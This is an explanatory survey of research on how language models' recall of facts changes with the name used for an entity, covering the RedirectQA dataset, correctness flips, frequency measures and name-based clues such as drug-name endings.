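# How language models' recall of facts depends on the name used for an entity

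## What it means for recall to depend on a name

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers create it mainly through pretraining. They have the program predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles, and they adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Through this process, the model learns grammar, style and facts. A user who asks a model where Dante was born will usually get the answer Florence, even if the model has no encyclopedia or search engine to consult.

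A model's recall of a fact can depend on the name used in the question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may answer a question about the Brazilian footballer Pelé correctly but miss the same question when it uses his birth name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Pelé is only an illustration, but their results include real cases. In one, the model Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

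Both questions are about the same man, so they have the same right answer. But the model receives only tokens, and nothing in the tokens of the two names shows that they refer to the same person. Any connection between the names has to come from the training text.

### Recall without looking anything up

Researchers usually test what a model can recall from its parameters with closed-book question answering, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). The model gets only the question. In an open-book test, it also gets a passage to read, so a correct answer may come from the passage rather than from the model's parameters.

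Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, show that nanochat models answer far more questions correctly from memory when their training data contains the answer, but still often fail to recall it. Nanochat is a family of small models whose pretraining data anyone can inspect, and the researchers sorted about 14,000 questions by whether that data contained the answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters got 19.6% right where the data contained the answer and 0.8% where it did not. When the researchers gave the model the relevant passage, its score on the first group rose to 46.8%.

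*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides a second demonstration, using models trained on anonymized text. On LAMA, a set of simple factual prompts, a model with three billion parameters scored 40.3% after training on ordinary text and 3.8% after training on the anonymized version.

### The entity and its names

An entity is the person, place, organisation or thing itself. A surface form, or name, is a particular string that refers to it. Different spellings count as different surface forms, as with "Pelé" and "Pele". The canonical name is the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, and every other name is an alias. Pelé's many aliases include "Dico", which his family called him, and "Edison", which appears in many documents in place of "Edson" because of a mistake on his birth certificate.

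*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes variability, where one entity has several names, from ambiguity, where several entities share a name. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are an example of variability because both refer to the same team. "Obama" is ambiguous because it could mean Barack or Michelle. When recall of a fact depends on which name is used for an entity, the issue is variability, but ambiguity makes this harder to measure. For example, at least four younger footballers have also played as Pelé, and a plain text search for "Pelé" picks up all of them.

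### Four measures that can come apart

People say loosely that a model does well on "common" or "well-known" things. At least four different quantities hide in that phrase.

Name frequency is how often the training data uses a particular name for the entity. Entity frequency is how often the training data mentions the entity under any name. Fact frequency is the number of training passages in which the entity and the answer to a particular question both occur. Popularity is public interest in the entity, which researchers usually measure by views of its Wikipedia page. It often rises and falls with the three frequencies, but it is not a property of the training data.

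Vesna Quill is the stage name of an invented singer who was born Greta Almonsen in Bergen. Suppose that, apart from the few passages that use two of her names at once, the training data mentions her as follows.

| Name | Mentions | Passages that also mention Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Vesna Quill | 900 | 3 |
| Greta Almonsen | 60 | 9 |
| V. Quill | 40 | 0 |
| All names | 1,000 | 12 |

The name frequency of "Greta Almonsen" is 60, while the entity frequency is 1,000 whichever name a question uses. The fact frequency is 12 for the question of where she was born, but it might be 700 for the question of what she does for a living, since almost everything about her mentions singing. The second question would then have about sixty times the support of the first, even though both use the same name for the same woman. If a documentary about her came out after the developers had collected their data,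 her page views might jump from 400 a month to 50,000, but none of the counts in the table would change.

A name can be uncommon overall and still be the one the training text mostly uses when stating a given fact. In the last column, for example, most of the passages that give the birthplace use the rare name. This could easily happen with a birth name, which tends to appear in biographical notes.

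### What studies of rare entities found

The first research on this studied entities without considering their names. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They wrote one question template for each of 16 types of fact ("In what city was ... born?") and filled in the entity's name. They measured an entity's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, partly because counting entities across a training corpus takes a lot of computation, and partly because developers had not released the training data for models such as GPT-3.

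Mallen and colleagues tested ten models. The strongest, GPT-3 davinci-003, correctly answered 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. The correlation between the logarithm of popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for that model and about 0.1 for the much smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B. Greater size helped mostly with popular entities, and GPT-Neo 20B correctly answered only 16% of the questions about the least popular ones. The researchers caution that page views, their measure of popularity, change over time and may not reflect how often people write about an entity.

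Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often facts appear in the training data. They used entity linking, software that matches each mention in a text to the entity it refers to, so that a document with "Alighieri" in it counts towards the same total as one with "Dante". For the question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough. When they checked 300 such documents by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, the accuracy of the model BLOOM-176B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of documents counted for a question went from 10 to 10,000.

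Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether questions about rare things are simply harder. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full corpus and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents to delete. It barely changed on those that had few, since the first model had already done poorly on them. This is good evidence that the documents cause the recall, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of documents that use different names, because the researchers deleted passages under all of an entity's names together.

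They also found that accuracy rose overall with the number of documents that mention only the entity in the question, but that this relation vanished among questions whose two entities occurred together in fewer than five documents. They attribute the overall relation to common entities co-occurring with more things. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, reached a compatible result after training models on a Wikipedia corpus in which they had marked the mentions of each entity. Accuracy on PopQA followed the joint count of entity and answer more closely than either count alone or page views.

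The models in those first two studies are several generations old, but the effect of frequency has outlived them. In the nanochat experiments of Gu and colleagues, closed-book accuracy more than doubled between answers that the data supported in one to five documents and answers with more than fifty. The exception was the smallest size, 561 million parameters, which recalled almost nothing at any frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. For 16 of the models they fitted the formula

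quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for its share of the training data), α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Those two quantities explained 60% of the variation. What has changed is the reading of the failures on rare facts, which early work put down to missing knowledge: Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, find that the strongest models store nearly all the facts tested and often cannot bring them up.

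### Why one name per entity was not enough

Each PopQA question uses one name for the entity. If a model gets the answer wrong, the fact may be missing from its parameters, or it may be there but not be recalled from that name. A single question cannot distinguish these cases. Nishida and colleagues make this objection to entity-based tests in general, and it applies to Kandpal's study too. Counting an entity's mentions under all its names gives a better total, but each question still uses only one of them.

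Asking more questions of the same kind does not separate the effect of the entity from the effect of its name. The canonical name is usually a common one, so entities with a high entity frequency tend to have a high name frequency too. Accuracy would therefore rise with entity frequency whether only the entity mattered or only the name did.

A second question that changes only the name can help show whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact. If Vesna Quill and Greta Almonsen are the same person, and the model gives the right birthplace for Quill but the wrong one for Almonsen, the change is called a correctness flip. It shows that the wrong answer was not simply due to a missing fact, because the model produced that fact when asked under the other name. If both answers are wrong, the test doesn't show whether the fact is missing.

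When changing the name changes a model's answer, the cause may not be a difference in recall, because a name can hint at the answer. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models did well on some types of question, such as nationality, partly by using clues in the name. Someone who has never heard of "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" could still sensibly guess that he is from Brazil or Portugal, but "Pelé" is much less of a hint. A model can therefore do better on such a question with an alias than with the canonical name, without recalling the fact any better.

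### Three hypotheses about storage

If flips occur and guessing does not explain all of them, there are different possible accounts of how the model holds the fact.

With name-indexed storage, the model stores facts separately under each name. What it learned about a woman under the name Vesna Quill doesn't help it answer questions that call her Greta Almonsen. With entity-indexed storage, the model stores each fact once and reaches it equally well from every name. Shared storage with name-dependent access lies between the two. The model stores each fact once but reaches it less reliably from some names than from others.

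The strong claim about frequency, associated with name-indexed storage, is that the only frequency that affects recall is that of the name in the question. If "Greta Almonsen" occurs 60 times, it should make no difference whether the woman is mentioned 60 times in all or 60,000. The weak claim is that name frequency has some effect in addition to that of entity frequency. The two claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for the weak one is not evidence for the strong one. In the best direct test so far, Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with both frequencies, which fits the weak claim and conflicts with the strong one.

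| Hypothesis | Correctness flips | Name frequency and entity frequency | A fact learned under one name and asked under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-indexed storage | Common wherever the training text supports the fact well under one name and poorly under the other | Accuracy follows name frequency; among equally frequent names, entity frequency makes no difference | The model fails, apart from lucky guesses |
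| Entity-indexed storage | Hardly any beyond chance and clues in the name | Accuracy follows entity frequency; among equally frequent entities, name frequency makes no difference | The model does as well as under the first name |
| Shared storage with name-dependent access | Some, mainly where one of the names is a poor route to the entity | Both make a difference | The model succeeds from some names and fails from others |

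Flips alone are evidence against entity-indexed storage, but they do little to decide between the other two hypotheses. Name frequencies can help more, although a name that is rarer overall may be the more common one in passages that state a particular fact. Nine of the twelve passages linking the invented singer to Bergen call her Greta Almonsen, her rarer name, so name-indexed storage predicts that a model will do better on her birthplace under that name. Over thousands of questions, name frequency may be a fair proxy for how often the text states a fact under that name, but it can be misleading for any single question.

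The last column of the table gives the sharpest contrast, provided the model could have learned that the two names refer to the same entity. Text like "Vesna Quill, born Greta Almonsen" supplies that link. Without such text in its training data, a model will fail to carry a new fact from one name to the other, however it stores facts. A model could also store facts differently for different entities. It could hold one set of facts about Pelé, whose two names appear together in many articles, and two unconnected sets about someone whose names almost never appear together.

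## Choosing entities that have several names

Testing for correctness flips requires pairs of questions that ask for the same fact in the same words, except for the entity's name. Comparing kinds of names takes thousands of these pairs, too many to write by hand, and some will be misleading. Nishida and colleagues built their dataset, RedirectQA, from facts in Wikidata and names in Wikipedia.

### How RedirectQA pairs names

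Wikidata stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Pelé, occupation, footballer). Nishida and colleagues used the same 16 relations as PopQA. They left out entities that shared a canonical name with another entity, because a question about one of them could have several right answers. They also left out facts whose subject or object had no Wikipedia page views in 2024. They then drew 500,000 of the remaining facts at random.

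The aliases come from Wikipedia's redirects, which are pages that forward the reader to an article with a different title. Looking up "NYT", for example, leads to "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors label many redirects with a category that describes how the two titles are related, such as initialisms for "NYT". Researchers can use these labels to compare different kinds of alias, such as birth names and misspellings.

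Some redirects are not other names for the entity they lead to. A book's title, for example, may redirect to the article about its author, and a question about the author's occupation makes no sense if the book's title replaces the author's name. The researchers therefore went through the common categories by hand, chose 33 in which the redirect is clearly a variant of the entity's name, and sorted them into three types.

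| Type | Categories | Example | Redirect instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 20, including birth names, pseudonyms, surnames and initialisms | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 |
| Spelling variants | 10, including changes to accents, capitals and punctuation | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 |
| Typical errors | 3: misspellings, wrong capitals and incorrect names | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 |

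The researchers then removed any redirect whose title was also the English label of a Wikidata entry, and they cut down the largest categories, such as titles without accents. Cutting these categories changes what an average over the whole dataset measures. *Building an Entity-Based Question Answering Dataset Using Wikipedia Redirect Information* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2025; in Japanese, title translated) describes a first version in which 7,104 of the 12,468 redirects were spelling variants, so an average mostly reflected the effect of dropping an accent or changing a hyphen.

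The final dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 redirect instances, each of which combines a fact with one alias. The counts in the table add up to more because a redirect can have several categories. Each redirect instance has a matching question that uses the canonical name. Because there are only about 1.1 aliases per fact, the dataset is much better for comparing an alias with the canonical name than for comparing two aliases of the same entity.

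A model's answer can also change when a question is reworded slightly. Nishida and colleagues therefore wrote each question in two ways, once with PopQA's template and once with a paraphrase by GPT-4o, for a total of 61,120 questions. They accepted any listed name of the answer, so "soccer" counted as correct where Wikidata has "association football".

Flips were common in all 13 models tested, but what a flip means depends on which two names produced it.

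### Names that refer to something else as well

"Buffalo" is an everyday short name for Buffalo, New York, but it is also the name of an animal and of several smaller American towns. If a model gives a wrong answer about "Buffalo", it may have recalled a correct fact about one of the others.

*To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tests models on 49 ambiguous names of seven types, including "Apple", and separates knowing what a name can refer to from choosing the right meaning for a particular question. A model that can do the first but not the second will fail some questions about facts it can recall. The problem remains even when models are given the relevant text. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different people who share a name, such as Michael Jordan, and asked questions like where Michael Jordan studied. The models often merged details about different people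 into one answer.

RedirectQA's filter removes an alias that is the main label of another Wikidata entry, but it can miss one that several entities share if it isn't the main label of any of them. Wikipedia editors also reduce this ambiguity, because when a title has several common meanings, they usually create a page listing them instead of a redirect. The remaining risk is probably greatest among the 977 redirects from surnames, the 800 from initialisms and the 395 from given names.

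### Names that share words

Some aliases contain most of the canonical name. "Kevin James Kiermaier" only adds a middle name to "Kevin Kiermaier", the name of a baseball player, and "Beesleys Point Bridge" only drops the apostrophe from "Beesley's Point Bridge". A model that answers correctly under both names can handle a middle name or a missing apostrophe, but this is little evidence that it has connected two different names. "Alfred Allendale", a pen name of the English writer Theodore Hook, is a better test because the two names share no words.

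Shared words can also produce flips that are hard to interpret. In the 2025 experiments, Pythia-12B correctly named Warren Buffett as the father of "Howard Graham Buffett", but for "Howard G. Buffett" it answered "Howard Buffett". Warren Buffett's father was also called Howard Buffett, so the model may have confused two members of the family. Or it may have just repeated the name in the question.

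Pairs of names that share words can be kept, but they belong in a separate group. RedirectQA's categories are a fairly easy way to separate them, though an imperfect one. A pseudonym (374 redirects) often shares no words with the canonical name, while a birth name (1,029 redirects) may keep the first name or the surname.

### Names that give away the answer

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed how much clues in names can affect the answers of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. BERT may therefore have guessed Marais's language from the name "Jean".

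Poerner and colleagues removed questions with revealing names from LAMA in two steps. They first deleted every question whose answer appears inside the entity's name, such as the question of who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about a person's language, nationality or places of birth and death, they then tested BERT on each part of the name separately, with prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language". If the right answer was among BERT's top three, they deleted the original question. This step removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

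BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. When the researchers replaced the name with a list of numbers, learned from Wikipedia, that represented the entity, the score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. This is evidence that the remaining questions were not simply harder.

Newer models use such clues too. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was given the statement that Li Wei lived in Russia but still answered a question about the country based on the name's cultural associations. How much a clue helps depends on how precise the answer has to be. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that even people find it hard to tell Argentine names from Uruguayan ones, so a Spanish name may reveal the continent but not the country.

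Clues in names can produce misleading flips, and they can also hide a real difference in recall, because if both names contain the clue, a model can guess the answer correctly from either one. RedirectQA's filters, which remove ambiguous names, do not remove names that contain clues.

### Drug names that reveal the class of drug

Drug names are an extreme case because the people who coin them deliberately include the clue. Under a World Health Organization system, drugs of the same class share a standard part of the name, usually the ending, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models answer from these endings or from knowledge of the particular drug.

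The first test used invented drug names such as "dimicillin", which has a meaningless beginning and a real ending. Ten models had to choose among the definition that fits the ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The real ending made the models more likely to choose the matching definition, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. Some models even accepted "tablecillin" as a medicine.

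The second experiment covered 653 real drugs. For each one, the researchers replaced the beginning of the name, the ending, or both with meaningless letters, in ten different ways. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to the right answer. If p is the probability with the real name, pₑ with only the real ending, p_b with only the real beginning, and p₀ with neither, the scores are

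ending score = (pₑ − p₀) / (p − p₀)

beginning score = (p_b − p₀) / (p − p₀)

whole-name score = 1 − ending score − beginning score

averaged over the ten replacements. Suppose a model gives the right definition of ampicillin a probability of 0.9, and that this falls to 0.7 with only "-cillin" left, to 0.2 with only "ampi-" left, and to 0.1 with neither. The ending score is then 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three quarters of the effect of the name.

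In the yes-or-no format, the researchers asked the model whether a drug is effective and appropriate for treating a certain condition, and p was the probability of "Yes". They put a drug in a "no signal" group if the gap between p and p₀ was not reliably above 0.1. They grouped the other drugs by which of the three scores was highest, or called them mixed if the top two were within 0.1 of each other. The results below are for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose training data is public.

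| What the answer depended on | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 384 drugs (59%) | 334 drugs (51%) |
| Ending | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) |
| Whole name | 115 (18%) | 172 (26%) |
| Beginning | 11 (2%) | 34 (5%) |
| Mixed | 23 (4%) | 33 (5%) |

*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes the "no signal" group as drugs for which the model showed little sign of specific knowledge. The multiple-choice result supports this well, because the right definition ranked first only 24% of the time, about as often as a random pick from four options. The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence, because the gap between real and meaningless names is also small when a model says "Yes" to both. For the ending group, a high ending score means that the ending is enough to produce the answer, but the model may still know other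 things about the drug.

In the study's multiple-choice format, the ending score tended to be higher for drugs that were rarer in Olmo's training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.21). The yes-or-no format showed no significant relation. If models compensate for rare names by using their endings, a test that uses drug names will underestimate the effect of name frequency.

Asking the model to explain its answers does not reliably reveal the shortcut. Mo and colleagues took 70 drugs from the ending group and asked Olmo to choose a definition for each and give a reason. It chose the right definition for 56 and mentioned the ending in only three.

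### Drug names that suggest a wrong answer

A clue in a name can also mislead a model. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to list the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. The models often took the names literally. One model, trained specifically on Chinese medicine, listed saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten ingredients. If the medicine had an alias that did not mention the horn, the model might well give a different answer, regardless of what it had stored about the ingredients.

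Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely primarily on names, but they support this with examples and give no count. Their second test, in which models judged whether a list of ingredients was correct, is inconclusive. Four of the eight models answered "Yes" to every list, so their 50% scores are not evidence about the role of names.

They did count another kind of guess, the default answer. The same specially trained model listed licorice for 153 of the 220 medicines, though only 55 contain it. Default answers also affect questions about people. In RedirectQA, Pythia-12B answered "actor" for both "Jack Back" and "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of the name of the baseball player Stan Coveleski. If either man had been an actor, the guess would have counted as correct.

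### A checklist for pairs of names

A pair is safe to use for a given question if it passes all of these checks:

1. Both names refer to the same entity, and the answer is correct for it under either name.
2. Neither name has another common meaning that fits the question.
3. The names share no distinctive word. If they do, the pair goes into a separate group for spelling variants and partial names.
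4. Neither name contains the answer.
5. The form of the name does not suggest the answer. One way to check is to put an invented name of the same form into the question, as with "dimicillin", and see whether the model still gives the right answer.
6. The right answer is not one that the model gives by default when it doesn't recognise a name.

David Guetta and his alias "Jack Back" are a suitable pair for a question about his occupation. The names share no words, no other well-known person performs as Jack Back, and neither name suggests a DJ. The model's default answer seems to be "actor", so an answer of "DJ" is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

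The names "Buffalo, New York" and "Buffalo" fail several checks when the question is which country the city is in. The short name has other meanings and is part of the longer one. The longer name also gives away the answer, since a model only has to recognise "New York" to reply "the United States".

The third pair is propranolol, a heart medicine, and its brand name, Inderal. The pair fails the fifth check if the question is about the drug's class, because "-olol" is the standard ending for beta blockers and "Inderal" doesn't have it. A model could answer correctly for propranolol and incorrectly for Inderal without any difference in recall. The pair passes if the question is which scientist led the drug's development, because neither name gives a clue that the answer is James Black.

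## Measuring how often an answer changes with the name

A single pair of questions, such as the ones about David Guetta and Jack Back, shows only that a correctness flip can happen. To find out how often it happens, researchers ask a model thousands of these pairs, mark each answer right or wrong, and count the outcomes. The same counts can make the effect of names look small or large, depending on which ratio the researchers calculate.

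### Marking an answer right or wrong

For RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues put 15 worked examples before each question, one for each of the other types of fact, so that the model would give a short answer in the same style. All the examples used canonical names. The researchers counted a reply as right if its first line contained any accepted name for the answer.

This method can count a flip when both answers are true. If the list of accepted answers had "DJ" but not "turntablist", a model that gave one answer for David Guetta and the other for Jack Back would appear to flip. The list can also contain wrong answers. Nishida and colleagues (2025) mark Pythia-12B correct for answering "Australia" when asked which country Beesley's Point Bridge is in, but the bridge stood in New Jersey. The model said "Australia" with and without the apostrophe, so they counted both answers as correct. An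 error like this distorts accuracy more than it distorts the number of flips, since the same wrong answer is accepted for both names.

A correctness flip is also narrower than a change of answer. If a model calls a singer a boxer under one name and an actor under another, its answer has changed, but both answers are wrong, so there is no flip and Nishida and colleagues count the pair as consistent. A model that gets every question wrong would therefore be perfectly consistent, so they report pairs answered correctly under the canonical name separately from pairs answered incorrectly under it.

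### A worked example with 14,489 pairs

Before building the final dataset, Nishida and colleagues ran a pilot on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They took 4,292 facts from PopQA and added aliases from Wikipedia's redirects, which gave 14,489 pairs, each with a canonical name and an alias.

| | Right under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
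| Right under alias | 4,285 | 608 | 4,893 |
| Wrong under alias | 2,821 | 6,775 | 9,596 |
| Total | 7,106 | 7,383 | 14,489 |

The figure of 2,821 comes from subtraction (14,489 − 4,285 − 608 − 6,775). The table gives five useful rates.

flip rate = (2,821 + 608) / 14,489 = 23.7%

accuracy under the canonical name = 7,106 / 14,489 = 49.0%

accuracy under the alias = 4,893 / 14,489 = 33.8%

loss rate = 2,821 / 7,106 = 39.7%

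gain rate = 608 / 7,383 = 8.2%

The loss rate is the share of facts recalled under the canonical name that the model misses under the alias. The gain rate is the share of facts missed under the canonical name that the model recalls under the alias. Pythia-12B's loss rate was about 40%. Its flip rate was lower, at 23.7%, mainly because the total includes 6,775 pairs that the model got wrong under both names, which cannot count as losses.

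The two accuracies also limit what the flip rate can be. They differ by 15.3 percentage points, so at least 15.3% of the pairs have to flip, even if an alias never does better than the canonical name. The other 8.4 points come from flips that cancel out: 608 in one direction and 608 of the 2,821 in the other. At the opposite extreme, if success under one name were unrelated to success under the other, the expected flip rate would be

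0.490 × 0.662 + 0.510 × 0.338 ≈ 49.7%

The observed rate is less than half of that, so a model that answers correctly under one name is more likely to answer correctly under the other. This is weak evidence that the model stores the fact once, because questions that are easy to guess under any name would produce the same pattern.

The 14,489 pairs cover fewer facts than that, because each fact has 3.4 aliases on average and the result for its canonical name is counted again with each alias. An entity with ten redirects therefore has ten times the weight of an entity with one, and well-known entities probably have more redirects. The choice of aliases matters too. In an earlier pilot with 7,929 pairs, Nishida and colleagues (2025) found almost the same accuracy for canonical names, 49.9%, but a flip rate of 20.3% and a loss rate of 32.0%. That pilot required an exact match with an accepted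 answer, which may also have contributed to the difference. The 40% is a result for one model and one collection of aliases, so it shouldn't be quoted as a general rate.

### Spelling variants, errors and different names

For Pythia-12B, Nishida and colleagues (2025) give separate counts for each type of alias in the first version of RedirectQA.

| Type of alias | Right under both | Right only under canonical name | Right only under alias | Wrong under both | Flip rate | Loss rate | Gain rate |
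|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 766 | 351 | 215 | 3,399 | 12.0% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Spelling variants | 2,550 | 478 | 235 | 3,841 | 10.0% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Typical errors | 129 | 52 | 21 | 503 | 10.4% | 28.7% | 4.0% |

The loss rate for alternative names and abbreviations is twice the rate for spelling variants, even though the flip rates for all types of name lie between 10% and 12%. The flip rates don't show this difference because the model answered 43% of the canonical questions correctly in the spelling group but only 24% in the group with alternative names, so it had far fewer correct answers to lose in the second group.

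The 2026 study extended the comparison to 13 models. Ten had public training data: four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2, ranging from 400 million to 32 billion parameters. The other three were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4o-mini. Nishida and colleagues found that, much as before, models were most consistent with spelling variants and least consistent with alternative names and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between.

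Typical errors often change as little of the name as spelling variants do. When the baseball player Carl Pavano became "Karl Pavano", Pythia-12B changed its answer for his sport to ice hockey. The number of letters that differ therefore can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason is that writers often leave out accents and hyphens but rarely write "Karl Pavano", so the model has seen the misspelling much less often. However, the table's loss rate for typical errors is based on only 181 canonical successes, so it is less precise than the other two.

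Among alternative names and abbreviations, initialisms were especially hard. Pythia-12B correctly identified *Neverwinter Nights 2: Mysteries of Westgate* as a role-playing game but labeled "NWN2:MOW" an action game. Models may have failed on some initialisms because they were ambiguous. They did better with long names, which Nishida and colleagues suggest may preserve clues that a short form drops. Many long names also contain most of the canonical name.

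The 2025 paper's figures for long and short names are not usable because its text and tables conflict. The text describes long names as easier, but the tables give a loss rate of 36.7% for long names and 12.8% for short ones. The two labels may be swapped.

### Larger models

In several model families, larger models were more consistent, but consistency did not improve steadily with size across all families and types of name. Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini, which were further trained to follow instructions, also changed their answers when the name changed.

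A larger model can be more consistent without being better at connecting names. A small model gets some questions right by luck, and it tends to lose those answers when anything in the question changes. If a smaller share of a larger model's correct answers are lucky, its loss rate will be lower even if it is no better at using aliases. The four sizes of OLMo 2 also differ in how long they were trained, though they learned from the same mixture of text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

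### When the alias works better

For 608 pairs in the pilot, Pythia-12B answered incorrectly under the canonical name but correctly under the alias. In RedirectQA, it answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro played, but gave the right answer, soccer, when he was called "Pepillo II". It also called the musician George Clanton a boxer, but correctly answered "singer" for "Mirror Kisses", a name he used to record under.

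Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model does not always recall a fact best from the name people treat as standard. This is plausible, since the training text may state a fact mostly under another name, as with the invented singer's birthplace. But the examples are weak evidence, because both aliases contain clues. "Mirror Kisses" sounds like a musical act, and a nickname followed by a Roman numeral was common among Spanish footballers of that period.

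Luck could also explain many of these cases. The gain rates in the 2025 table are all between 4% and 6%, whether the alias is a pseudonym or just omits a hyphen. If aliases often helped models recall a fact, the gain rate should be higher for very different names, so the nearly constant rate looks more like lucky guessing.

A model that guesses will sometimes be right under the alias and wrong under the canonical name (a gain), and about as often the reverse (a loss). If the gains are due to luck, their number is a rough estimate of how many losses are also due to chance, and one can subtract it from the total number of losses.

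| Test on Pythia-12B | Losses | Gains | Net losses | Net losses as a share of canonical successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of 14,489 pairs | 2,821 | 608 | 2,213 | 31% |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 351 | 215 | 136 | 12% |
| Spelling variants | 478 | 235 | 243 | 8% |
| Typical errors | 52 | 21 | 31 | 17% |

The subtraction removes too much if some aliases actually work better, because it then treats a real effect as noise. For alternative names and abbreviations, the share of canonical successes lost because of the name could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. The contrast with spelling variants also shrinks, from a factor of two to a factor of one and a half.

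### Ordinary sensitivity to wording

A model's answer can change when any part of a question changes. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues study how replacing a word with a synonym or adding a phrase that seeks agreement makes models answer yes-or-no questions inconsistently, in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. Some of the flips between "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" could happen simply because the new name changes the prompt slightly, which can be enough to change an uncertain answer.

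To separate the two effects, a researcher needs to know how often answers change when the name stays the same but the rest of the question is reworded. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly under the canonical name. It gets 300 wrong when the alias replaces that name in the same sentence, and 120 wrong when the sentence is reworded but the canonical name is kept. Changing the name therefore causes 180 more errors than rewording does. If rewording had caused 280 errors, the difference would be only 20, and little of the effect could be attributed to the name.

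Both comparisons have to start from the same 1,000 correct answers. Lucky guesses among them will then inflate both losses by a similar amount, so subtracting one loss from the other removes most of their effect. The worked examples before the question should also stay the same, since changing them also changes the prompt. The control is still imperfect because there is no exact way to define when a paraphrase and a new name change the prompt equally. Several paraphrases per question would give a better baseline than one.

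Nishida and colleagues don't report this rate, though they could calculate it because they asked every question in two wordings. Instead, they repeated the comparison between names in the second wording and found much the same patterns across models and types of name. This shows that the results don't depend on an oddity of one template, but not how much of the flipping is specific to names. A model that changed its answers to a random fifth of all questions after any edit would also have the same flip rate in both wordings.

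Even without the control, there is other evidence that the name matters. If sensitivity to wording had no preferred direction, the pilot would have about as many losses (right answers turned wrong) as gains (wrong answers turned right). It has 2,821 losses and 608 gains. Pairs that share a fact are not independent, but that could hardly account for a ratio of more than four to one. The model also loses more answers when the name is replaced with a new one than when only a hyphen is removed. This evidence is weaker because the groups contain different entities. The model knew less about those in the group with alternative names, and its recall of those facts may have been easier to disrupt.

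So the average disadvantage of aliases is real for Pythia-12B, but we still don't know how many of the individual flips would have happened after any rewording.

### Names and sentences in nine languages

Wording can greatly affect the results of a factual recall test. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, studied MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages. Its makers translated the sentence templates and the names separately and then combined them, which often produced ungrammatical sentences. For instance, the Russian sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya used the masculine form of "was born".

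Semenov and Sennrich compared these sentences in nine languages with whole-sentence translations from Google Translate. They gave Llama 2 7B the start of each sentence and checked whether it ranked the right ending above all the wrong ones, of which there were up to 50. With the Google translations, the share of facts it got right rose from 51% to 59% in Russian, from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, but hardly changed in Spanish or Croatian. Some of the original sentences had a different meaning. For example, the Czech template for capital cities used the word for financial capital, and fixing it raised the score on questions asking for a country's capital from 52% to 89%.

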